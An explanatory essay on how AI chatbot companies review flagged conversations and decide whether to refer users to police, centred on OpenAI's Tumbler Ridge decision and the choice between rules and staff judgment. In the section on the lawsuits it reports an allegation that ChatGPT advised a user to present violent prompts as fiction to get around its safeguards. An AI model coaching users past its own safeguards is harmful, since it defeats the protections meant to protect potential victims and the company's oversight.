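# Structured rules or staff judgment for escalating flagged AI misuse cases

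## How a flagged conversation becomes a decision

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta, forbid uses such as planning an attack or producing sexual images of children. To enforce these rules, they run automated systems that scan users' conversations and mark, or "flag", a conversation or account when they detect a possible breach or a sign of danger. Staff review flagged cases and usually either dismiss the case or ban the account. Occasionally the company reports the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a referral.

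A company can err by referring too few flagged users to police or too many. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), for not warning police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. But a company that refers users too readily sends armed officers to the homes of people who were joking or writing fiction. Staff have to weigh these risks in each case, usually with only typed words as evidence. They can talk each case through, follow fixed rules and scores, or work from a set list of factors and then use their own judgment.

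### From flag to outcome

The fullest published description of how a flagged conversation becomes a decision is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). OpenAI first uses automated tools to examine what users write and how they behave. It runs classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI says people then review what the tools flag because the tools can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

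Trained reviewers with limited access to users' information read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, lower its priority, find a violation, or escalate it to a more senior or specialised level of review. Threats to other people seem to have a separate queue. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an OpenAI statement that conversations about planning to harm others go to "specialized pipelines".

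At this stage, OpenAI asks its reviewers whether the user broke a rule and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The answers can differ. Someone who asks for help wording a threat to a neighbour has broken the rules but may never go near the neighbour, while someone who spends a week asking only permissible questions may still be dangerous. Reviewers can mostly tell from the text whether a user broke a rule, but to judge whether the user is dangerous they must predict what a stranger will do. Most of the dispute over method is about how to make that prediction.

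OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, those with indicators of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk "using structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It says its referral criteria are "flexible" because a user may pose a real danger without telling a chatbot the target, means and timing of an attack.

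"Structured criteria" could mean a scored instrument with a cut-off, a list of factors that investigators rate before deciding for themselves, or a page of headings that somebody fills in afterwards. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell which factors count, how investigators combine them, or whether anyone must act on a high rating. The word "flexible" suggests that no score dictates the referral, and OpenAI's explanation suggests that target, means and timing were the natural starting point, which it then loosened. If so, the arrangement is closest to structured judgment. But this is a guess based on two adjectives, and the post could equally describe staff who discuss cases freely and also fill in a form.

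Most cases that lead to action end in a ban, and OpenAI says that even bans for violence usually stay between the company and the user. It disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI can also notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to support the teenager's safety and cannot read the conversations. In April OpenAI was also preparing a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact to alert when they may need support. Both kinds of notice work better when the danger is to the user than when it is to someone else, because the parent or contact may be the target or may not believe the warning.

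A mistaken ban is also easier to correct than a mistaken referral to the police. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, and those users presumably got their accounts back, but nobody can undo a police visit. The total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. An unknown share of these were for misuse, since the total also includes accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on supported countries. Even so, no staff could discuss cases at anything near that rate, so a company can deliberate only on the small remainder that software and quick review have already picked out.

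### What the other companies publish

Anthropic describes how it detects misuse in some detail but says very little about referrals. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are versions of Claude, and each monitors conversations in real time for a particular kind of violation. When one detects a violation, Anthropic can stop Claude's reply or add instructions to steer it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lists warnings, limits, suspension and termination as possible actions against accounts. Anthropic's Unified Harm Framework covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to individual autonomy. The company calls it a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system, and uses it to develop policies and enforcement procedures. Its description doesn't suggest that a reviewer could use the framework to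 rate one user's case.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Florida arrest report that is the main source on how conversations with Claude reach the police. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, that one user's statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, and that this team reported them. OpenAI's process follows the same order. The account comes from the investigators, not Anthropic, and "key phrases" may be a simplification, since Anthropic describes using language models, not word lists.

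Anthropic's published standard for such a report is a clause in its privacy policy, which Constantin quotes. It allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The wording is broader than OpenAI's test, since it covers property and does not require that the harm be imminent. But it sets out when Anthropic may share data, whereas OpenAI's test describes when the company does notify the police. Preventing harm is one of four grounds in the July version of the policy, according to a forum post, *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026). The others are legal compliance, action against fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcement of the company's terms together with protection of its rights and safety.

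In a referral, the company contacts the police, while in a government request, the police contact the company. Anthropic answers government requests only with valid legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, unless it believes there is an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death. A judge may therefore have reviewed a request before the company hands anything over, whereas only the company's own staff review a referral before the police get involved.

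The published wording from Meta and Google is even less detailed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks privacy policies, quotes a Meta clause that lets the company share information with law enforcement when it believes this is reasonably necessary to deal with illegal activity, protect people or prevent death. It also quotes Google's policy for YouTube Kids, a video service, which allows disclosure based on a "good-faith belief" that it is needed. Such clauses allow a company to disclose information but don't specify who reviews a chatbot user's case, in what stages or by what criteria.

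Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University and Michael Moreno, formerly a researcher there, examined what Anthropic, Meta and Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot ERNIE, tell the public on their websites. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, on 23 November 2026. Brinsa (2026) recounts the study in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Public statements can show what a company has committed to, but they are poor evidence of what its reviewers do. A company with a careful internal procedure and a vague website would look the same in such a study as a company with no procedure.

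Brinsa, who writes about chatbot failures, makes a related complaint about Anthropic, that its policies establish what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. The complaint seems right, and most of it applies to OpenAI too. OpenAI has published the stages and some wording for the threshold, which is more than the others have, but an outsider couldn't work out from the post what OpenAI would do with a particular case.

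### Child abuse, hacking and biology

The method that suits threats of violence may not suit other flagged cases. With child sexual abuse material, the flag usually concerns a file, and possessing the file is itself the offence. For most of these files, the reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do and can follow a fixed rule. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which detects images already in a database of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a child and similar cases. In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic promises that it "will report" what it finds to the authorities, in keeping with a legal duty on US providers. The section on violence contains no such promise.

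Decisions in hacking cases depend on whether the work was authorised and on the account's pattern of use. The same request can come from a criminal or from a security engineer testing a system for its owner. Anthropic allows research that the owner has authorised, and users who do such work can apply to a verification programme for adjusted safeguards. Since single requests may look innocent, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account. In biology the content matters more, because instructions for making a pathogen more lethal are dangerous whoever has them. As with hacking, Anthropic relies on real-time blocks and runs a verification programme, in this case for life scientists. It notes that hitting a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

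Who needs a report also depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers areas including hacking, fraud, influence operations and biological misuse. In those cases the company disrupted the activity and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and with industry partners, who can use it to defend their own systems. A threat to shoot people concerns the local police and the people threatened, who may have only hours to act.

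Violence differs from other kinds of misuse because the words are so often lawful and ordinary. People write thrillers, vent about their bosses and ask about attacks in the news. A database of fingerprints can't separate these users from the dangerous ones, and a verification programme can't certify that a person is harmless. The choice between rules and judgment is hardest here, so the case below concerns violence.

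### The school timetable case

In this invented case, a user starts a role-play with a chatbot on Monday in which a character carries out a shooting at an unnamed school. On Tuesday the user mentions that the scenes are for a novel, and the role-play continues through Wednesday. On Thursday the user asks about the daily timetable of a real school in their own town. An automated system flags the account, and a reviewer opens it.

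The account belongs to an adult and has no earlier violations and no link to a parent's account. The user has never named a victim, mentioned owning or wanting a weapon, or given a date. The company does not know whether the user has written fiction before or has any connection with the school.

Almost none of these messages would worry a reviewer who saw it alone. Novelists write about school shootings and want accurate local details, and parents often ask about school hours. The sequence is worrying, especially the move from the story to a real place. The question about the timetable bears on target and timing but settles neither, and there is no sign of means. OpenAI's flexible criteria are meant for roughly this situation. A referral might stop a massacre, or it might subject a writer to a police search. A ban would be the easy compromise, but the company would lose its only view of what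 the user does next.

If the user had opened a new conversation each day, the software might have missed the sequence. OpenAI has worked on this problem for ChatGPT's own replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier worrying exchanges and that ChatGPT can use later. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore biology and cyber safety. In internal tests with cases of harm to others spread over several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 52% on ChatGPT's then-default model. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score would matter if human reviewers also relied on such notes, because a summary that left out the novel would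 make the user seem much more alarming.

### Three ways to decide

In staff deliberation, reviewers read the case and discuss it until they settle on an action. They have no set list of factors or way of combining them, so one reviewer might give most weight to the novel and another to the timetable.

With fixed rules and statistical scores, the company decides in advance how to handle all cases of a type. A fixed rule is a written instruction to take a specific action whenever a case meets a condition, such as "refer any user who asks about a real school after violent role-play." Statistical scores come from actuarial instruments, which use a fixed formula to combine scored items into a risk estimate or category.

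In structured professional judgment, assessors rate a set list of factors, then make the final decision themselves and give reasons. They would have to consider the stated purpose, the move from fiction to a real place and the lack of any sign of a weapon, but they would not have to follow a total score.

Rules, scores and deliberation can overlap. Companies that use rules or scores often let staff depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. If staff override a rule most of the time, the company is in practice deciding by deliberation, even if its written policy is to follow the rule.

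### The terms of measurement

To compare the methods, researchers measure how consistent they are and how well they predict. Consistency between assessors is called inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different assessors give the same case the same rating. The percentage of cases on which they agree overstates this, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each dismiss 90% of cases at random, without reading them. They will both dismiss 81% of cases and both escalate 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers who read the cases also dismiss 90% each, and agree on 91%, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better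 than chance.

To illustrate the terms for prediction, suppose that 10 of 100 flagged users will harm someone if nobody steps in. Reviewers call 17 of the 100 dangerous.

| | Would do harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called dangerous | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Passed over | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that end in the harm, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewers catch, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that they correctly pass over, 81 out of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of cases called dangerous that really are, 8 out of 17, or about 47%. So reviewers who score well on both sensitivity and specificity are still wrong about more than half of the cases they call dangerous. Positive predictive value also falls as the harm gets rarer, even if the reviewers'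 skill stays the same, and the real base rate for chatbot users would be far below 10%.

Predictive validity is how well a rating separates cases that later end in harm from those that do not. Researchers often express it as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so even a method with a high AUC can leave open how high a rating must be to justify calling the police.

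All these figures depend on someone eventually learning how each case turned out, which is doubtful for chatbot users. Suppose the company refers the user in the school case, officers visit, and no attack follows. Either the user was a novelist or the visit prevented a shooting, and the company cannot tell which. If it dismisses the case instead, it will probably hear of the outcome only if the user does something terrible enough to reach the news. Outcomes are visible only for cases handled in a certain way, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. If a company trained a score on its own past referrals, the training data would have the same gap.

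## What is known of real decisions, 2025 to 2026

Few decisions about flagged chatbot users become public, and those that do usually surface after a killing or an arrest. The best documented is OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to refer a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, to police. Even in this case, the evidence comes from OpenAI, unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and people suing the company, and their accounts conflict on who decided and why.

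### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

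All of that comes from OpenAI. Most of what else is known about the decision comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). According to the paper's unnamed sources, Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen staff debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to the paper that it had considered contacting the police. It also said that in such cases it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

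Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed it, and O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). At least 25 other people were injured.

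Local police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, the Journal reported. There is no sign that OpenAI knew this, or that the police knew about the violent scenarios OpenAI had seen. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues in SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026) that the police should judge whether a threat is credible. The case gives him some support, since an officer could have checked her name against the earlier visits. It is much harder to say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because the police might have removed guns again or might have just visited and left.

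### What the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. People who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, and the Province of British Columbia sued later that month. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account to be a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Chris Lehane heads that team, which handles public relations. One plaintiff alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. She makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning that she believes it but does not know it first-hand.

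British Columbia alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the allegation does not independently confirm the Journal's report. In another complaint, amended on 8 December, the husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI rejected the investigators' recommendation twice.

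Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. In a court filing of 6 December, OpenAI also denied that Altman was involved or that it was protecting its image or valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In his statement to Bond, Kwon did not say whether the investigators recommended a referral or who made the final decision. No court has ruled on any of these matters.

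The plaintiffs' quotations from the chats became public on 8 December. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reports that in spring 2025, before the ban, Van Rootselaar wrote of thinking about "a mass casualty attack". She added: "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." In other exchanges she said that she had access to firearms and asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and she later wrote that she was going to do it. Those messages directly concern means and target, but Johnson does not date them, and it isn't clear which messages the reviewers had in June.

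OpenAI objects that the plaintiffs quote the user's chats selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also counts more than 10,000 messages that never mention the school or any plaintiff. These figures are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved than of whether reviewers should have called the police, though they do suggest how much material surrounded the passages now in the news.

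The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. If that is right, a reviewer using any method can't be very reassured when a user says the scenes are for a novel, as in the school timetable case, though real novelists say the same thing.

### The revised criteria

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February 2026. In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that under its revised protocol OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. The revision introduced the flexible criteria and expert help with difficult cases that OpenAI described in its April post. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence. In April Altman apologised to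 the town for not alerting the police to the banned account.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. She did not mention anyone reviewing accounts cleared under the old criteria. If nobody did, OpenAI changed its criteria but let earlier decisions stand, including the one in this case. That would be a separate failure from the original decision, and arguably easier to fix.

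### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to more than 200 a quarter

OpenAI staff reportedly met in summer 2025 to work out criteria for alerting the police, using about ten cases. Some pushed to alert the authorities more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was then typical, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of the Journal's reporting. Ten cases are enough to show where colleagues disagree, but too few to show how a criterion will work across hundreds of millions of users, because a rule that fits all ten can still fail on other cases.

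OpenAI reported on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year is about four to eight a quarter, so the rate rose at least 25-fold. This comparison is rough because the earlier figure is second-hand and describes a typical year, and the two sources may not count referrals in the same way.

It helps to break the number of referrals into three factors:

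referrals = users × serious flagged cases per user × share of those cases referred

The 25-fold increase could reflect more users, better detection or looser criteria. User growth can't explain most of it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by the time eWEEK published *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*. If that number had also grown 25-fold, it would have started at about 36 million, far below ChatGPT's actual user count in 2025.

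The other two factors are much harder to separate. If the number of users doubled, a rise of 12.5 times is left to explain. Perhaps OpenAI's systems found five times as many serious cases and staff referred 2.5 times the share of them, but the reverse would give the same total. The factors also affect each other, since a more sensitive detector brings in weaker cases, and staff using unchanged criteria would refer a smaller share of those. Users may also have begun to write about violence more often, which would look the same as better detection.

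It would help outsiders somewhat if OpenAI published how many cases its staff reviewed each quarter. A test in which reviewers applied the old and new criteria to the same files would help more. The October announcement included neither. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement also left out which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, and how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

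Two hundred referrals a quarter is a little over two a day, far fewer than the 126,597 reports of child abuse material to NCMEC that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. Even after the increase, staff could therefore discuss every case that ends in a referral. Outsiders don't know how many cases staff would have to discuss to find those 200.

### Referrals that ended in an arrest or a dispute

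OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and one case seems to fit. In 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), he described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the chats to the county sheriff's office. Detectives compared them with messages he had sent the woman, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had named a target, a method and a deadline, so even a strict test would have caught him. It is less clear that he had the means, because he had claimed to have bought several guns but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

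The case of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo is less settled, although OpenAI linked to a news report about it as evidence that referrals work. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

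His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo, who recounts the case, does not report whether OpenAI disputes this. If the lawyer is right, the missing replies could matter a good deal, because a violent sentence the user volunteered means something different from one written after the chatbot proposed a dark story and asked what happened next. A reviewer at OpenAI can read both sides of the conversation, but a judge in Brazil may see only what the company sends.

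Anthropic's two known referrals both depended on what the user meant. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. A spokesperson said the safeguards process was "working as intended". The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by 4 September, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

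Anthropic was judging a threat against itself, which might make staff quicker to believe it. The delay of more than three days suggests that it didn't, or at least that nobody rushed. It's not public whether the delay came from detecting the message, reviewing it, or waiting for the weekend to end.

About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home. She told them she used Claude as a diary, and she faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). Her arrest report is the one that describes Anthropic's review process, but Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK covered it in *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

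Her arrest does not show that she would have attacked anyone, and the man in San Francisco may have been serious even though he was not arrested. The police and prosecutors were reacting to much the same words as the companies' reviewers, so their reaction is only partly independent evidence. Evidence from outside the chat, such as the messages the Florida analyst sent to his former girlfriend, is a better check on whether a referral was sound.

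### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Anyone who reads the June 2025 decision now knows how it ended, and that knowledge is very hard to set aside. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about the result. He told others that one of the outcomes had occurred, but varied which one, so many students believed in an ending that never happened. All of the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

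Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about one in three, while those who had read that the British won put it at more than half. The details they judged relevant also depended on the ending they had been given. Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates still shifted towards the ending they had read. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was.

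Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision, rather than how predictable they think its result was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation known to kill 8% of patients. The students had all the relevant information the surgeon had, so the result gave them no new evidence about whether operating was sensible. They still rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died. Students whom the researchers asked said outcomes should not count in such ratings, but they counted them anyway.

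Both studies used students and short written cases. Experienced investigators may do somewhat better, but they also have more at stake when the outcome is a massacre and their employer is in court. A more serious limit is that the students in the surgery case knew the odds, while nobody knows the odds for a chatbot user who writes about violence. An inquiry after an attack can also turn up useful facts, such as a second account. It isn't bias to change one's mind about OpenAI's process because of that account, but it probably is bias to decide, because of what happened in February, that the June messages were obviously a warning.

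O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has the same weakness. The people who reached that conclusion knew who the user was and what she had done. A fair test would require OpenAI to remove her name from the file, mix the file with those of other accounts banned for violence that month, and give the whole set to reviewers who did not recognise the case. This case is probably too famous for that now, but the company could do it with others. It would also need to count how many of the other accounts the new criteria pick out, because a rule that catches three thousand other users along with Van Rootselaar is very different from one that catches three.

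Outcome bias works in the other direction too. The San Francisco referral may look heavy-handed because no attack followed. If the man had turned up with a rifle, it would have looked prescient, even though Anthropic's staff would have had the same messages that Tuesday morning.

### What one missed case can show

A single failure is some evidence against a method, but its strength depends on how the case came to light. Suppose a company uses one of two methods, and outsiders think each equally likely. The better method misses 20% of the dangerous users who reach review, and the worse one misses 60%. If a researcher picked one of these users at random and found that the company had missed them, the odds would be three to one that the company uses the worse method.

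However, the Tumbler Ridge decision became public because it ended in a massacre, so it is not a random sample of the company's decisions. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten dangerous users reach review in a year. The better method has an 89% chance of missing at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the worse method is almost certain to. Learning only that the company missed somebody therefore raises the probability that it uses the worse method from 50% to about 53%. A known failure is similarly weak evidence whenever a method handles enough cases that even a good one will sometimes fail.

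We can learn much more from the details of a case than from the fact that it happened. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a banned user returned without OpenAI noticing, which is a flaw in detection regardless of how well the reviewers did their job. OpenAI's threshold also excluded a user who went on to kill. If the Journal is right, staff raised an alarm but failed to persuade the people with authority to act on it.

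The case doesn't show whether deliberation or rules failed, because the decision seems to have involved both. About a dozen people reportedly discussed it, and OpenAI says the decision then depended on a fixed test of whether there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Supporters of rules can argue that the discussion produced a split and left the choice to whoever had the most authority, while supporters of deliberation can reply that several people who read the messages judged them correctly and were blocked by a rigid threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the information needed to choose between these readings, which includes what the investigators recommended, what reasons the decision-maker gave, and whether the same threshold had correctly ruled out escalating other users' cases that summer.

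## The case for deciding by staff deliberation

Some OpenAI staff reportedly saw the Tumbler Ridge user as a real danger, but the case did not meet the company's threshold. Supporters of staff deliberation would have let the people who read the messages decide. They think no rule written in advance can capture what a conversation means, and that a decision this serious needs a person who has understood the conversation.

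### The same words in different conversations

"I'm going to kill him tonight" could be a line from a screenplay, a joke about a flatmate, a remark about a video game, or an actual plan. OpenAI has people review flagged conversations because its automated tools can miss a user's intent. It also notes that users discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and that a message that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern.

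A company could account for context in its rules, such as by exempting fiction. It would then need exceptions to that exemption for users who name a real school, who mention a novel only after the chatbot refuses a request, or whose main character has the user's own job and grievances. Supporters of deliberation expect that this list would never be complete. Someone who understands the conversation can deal with such details without a list.

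Software can also read context. OpenAI, for example, uses safety summaries to carry information between conversations. So the need for context doesn't by itself justify using people. But a language model that reads a whole conversation and forms an overall view is closer to a deliberating reviewer than to a formula. The need for context is therefore an argument against deciding in advance how to combine the facts, whether a person or a model does the reading.

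Some supporters go further and object that statistics describe groups, while a reviewer has to judge one unique person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reply with the example of a patient who asks how often a recommended operation works. No patient should be satisfied if the doctor answers that percentages don't matter because every patient is unique.

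Still, Grove and Meehl accept that choosing the group whose statistics apply can be hard. The user in the school timetable case is a writer of violent fiction, an adult with a clean record, and someone who asked about a real school after a violent role-play. The share of dangerous people probably differs between these groups. Choosing one takes judgment, although a company could do it once for all its cases.

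### Misuse that no rule covers yet

Suppose a user never mentions violence but asks an AI agent to record when a former partner's car leaves the house each morning. A rule about threatening language would miss this, while a reviewer would probably suspect stalking. Users also adapt to rules. Once people learn that fiction is exempt, some will present harmful requests as fiction.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein count the ability to notice an unfamiliar situation among the signs of real expertise, as when physicians realise that a patient fits no known category and start looking for the true diagnosis. But people who notice that a case is new may still be unable to predict how it will end. Kahneman and Klein also mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports, who had never had a chance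 to learn how such a building behaves. Reviewers may likewise be good at picking out unusual cases for closer study but poor at predicting what the user will do.

New kinds of misuse are also a problem for statistical scores. According to Kahneman and Klein, anyone building a formula needs a trustworthy list of variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A company trying to predict violence by chatbot users has few known attacks to learn from and rarely finds out what happened to users whose cases it dismissed. Its models and its users' habits may also change within months.

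Grove and Meehl concede that nobody can use a formula that doesn't exist. They also think clinics exaggerate the difficulty of building one, since a clerk could tally correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases. That would work for a common outcome such as a patient's relapse, but a company could follow several hundred flagged users without seeing one attack. This is a good practical reason to prefer deliberation to a formula, at least for now. It is a much weaker reason to reject fixed rules, because a company can write those without any data on outcomes.

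### Reasons for exposing a private conversation

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a worker, Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. A referral sends such private conversations to the police, and the user may face a criminal charge. Supporters of deliberation think a person should refer a user only after reading the conversation, and should be able to explain why. If a reviewer's reason is that the user asked about a real school right after writing about a shooting, the user can at least offer an explanation, which is hard to do in response to a risk score of 0.83.

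However, staff can discuss a case at length without giving reasons that others can examine. OpenAI staff reportedly debated the Tumbler Ridge account, but the company has published little about its reasons beyond the threshold. Careful reading also takes time, and the tiny team in the Pulitzer Center story cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

Skilled people often can't explain their judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how, but researchers identified the signs by questioning them about particular incidents. Some of the signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A reviewer with excellent instincts might likewise give a poor explanation, while a less able colleague gives a fluent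 one. This is a further difficulty for supporters of deliberation, who want both skill and good reasons but may not find them in the same person.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book opened the modern debate about clinical and statistical prediction, favoured formulas but also gave the best-known argument for departing from them. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs, which are so rare that the data behind it may not have included one, but we know that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go to the cinema.

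A flagged user with an alarming score might turn out to be in prison, and one with a low score might write that he is sitting outside his victim's house with a gun. A company would be foolish to stick to the score in either case.

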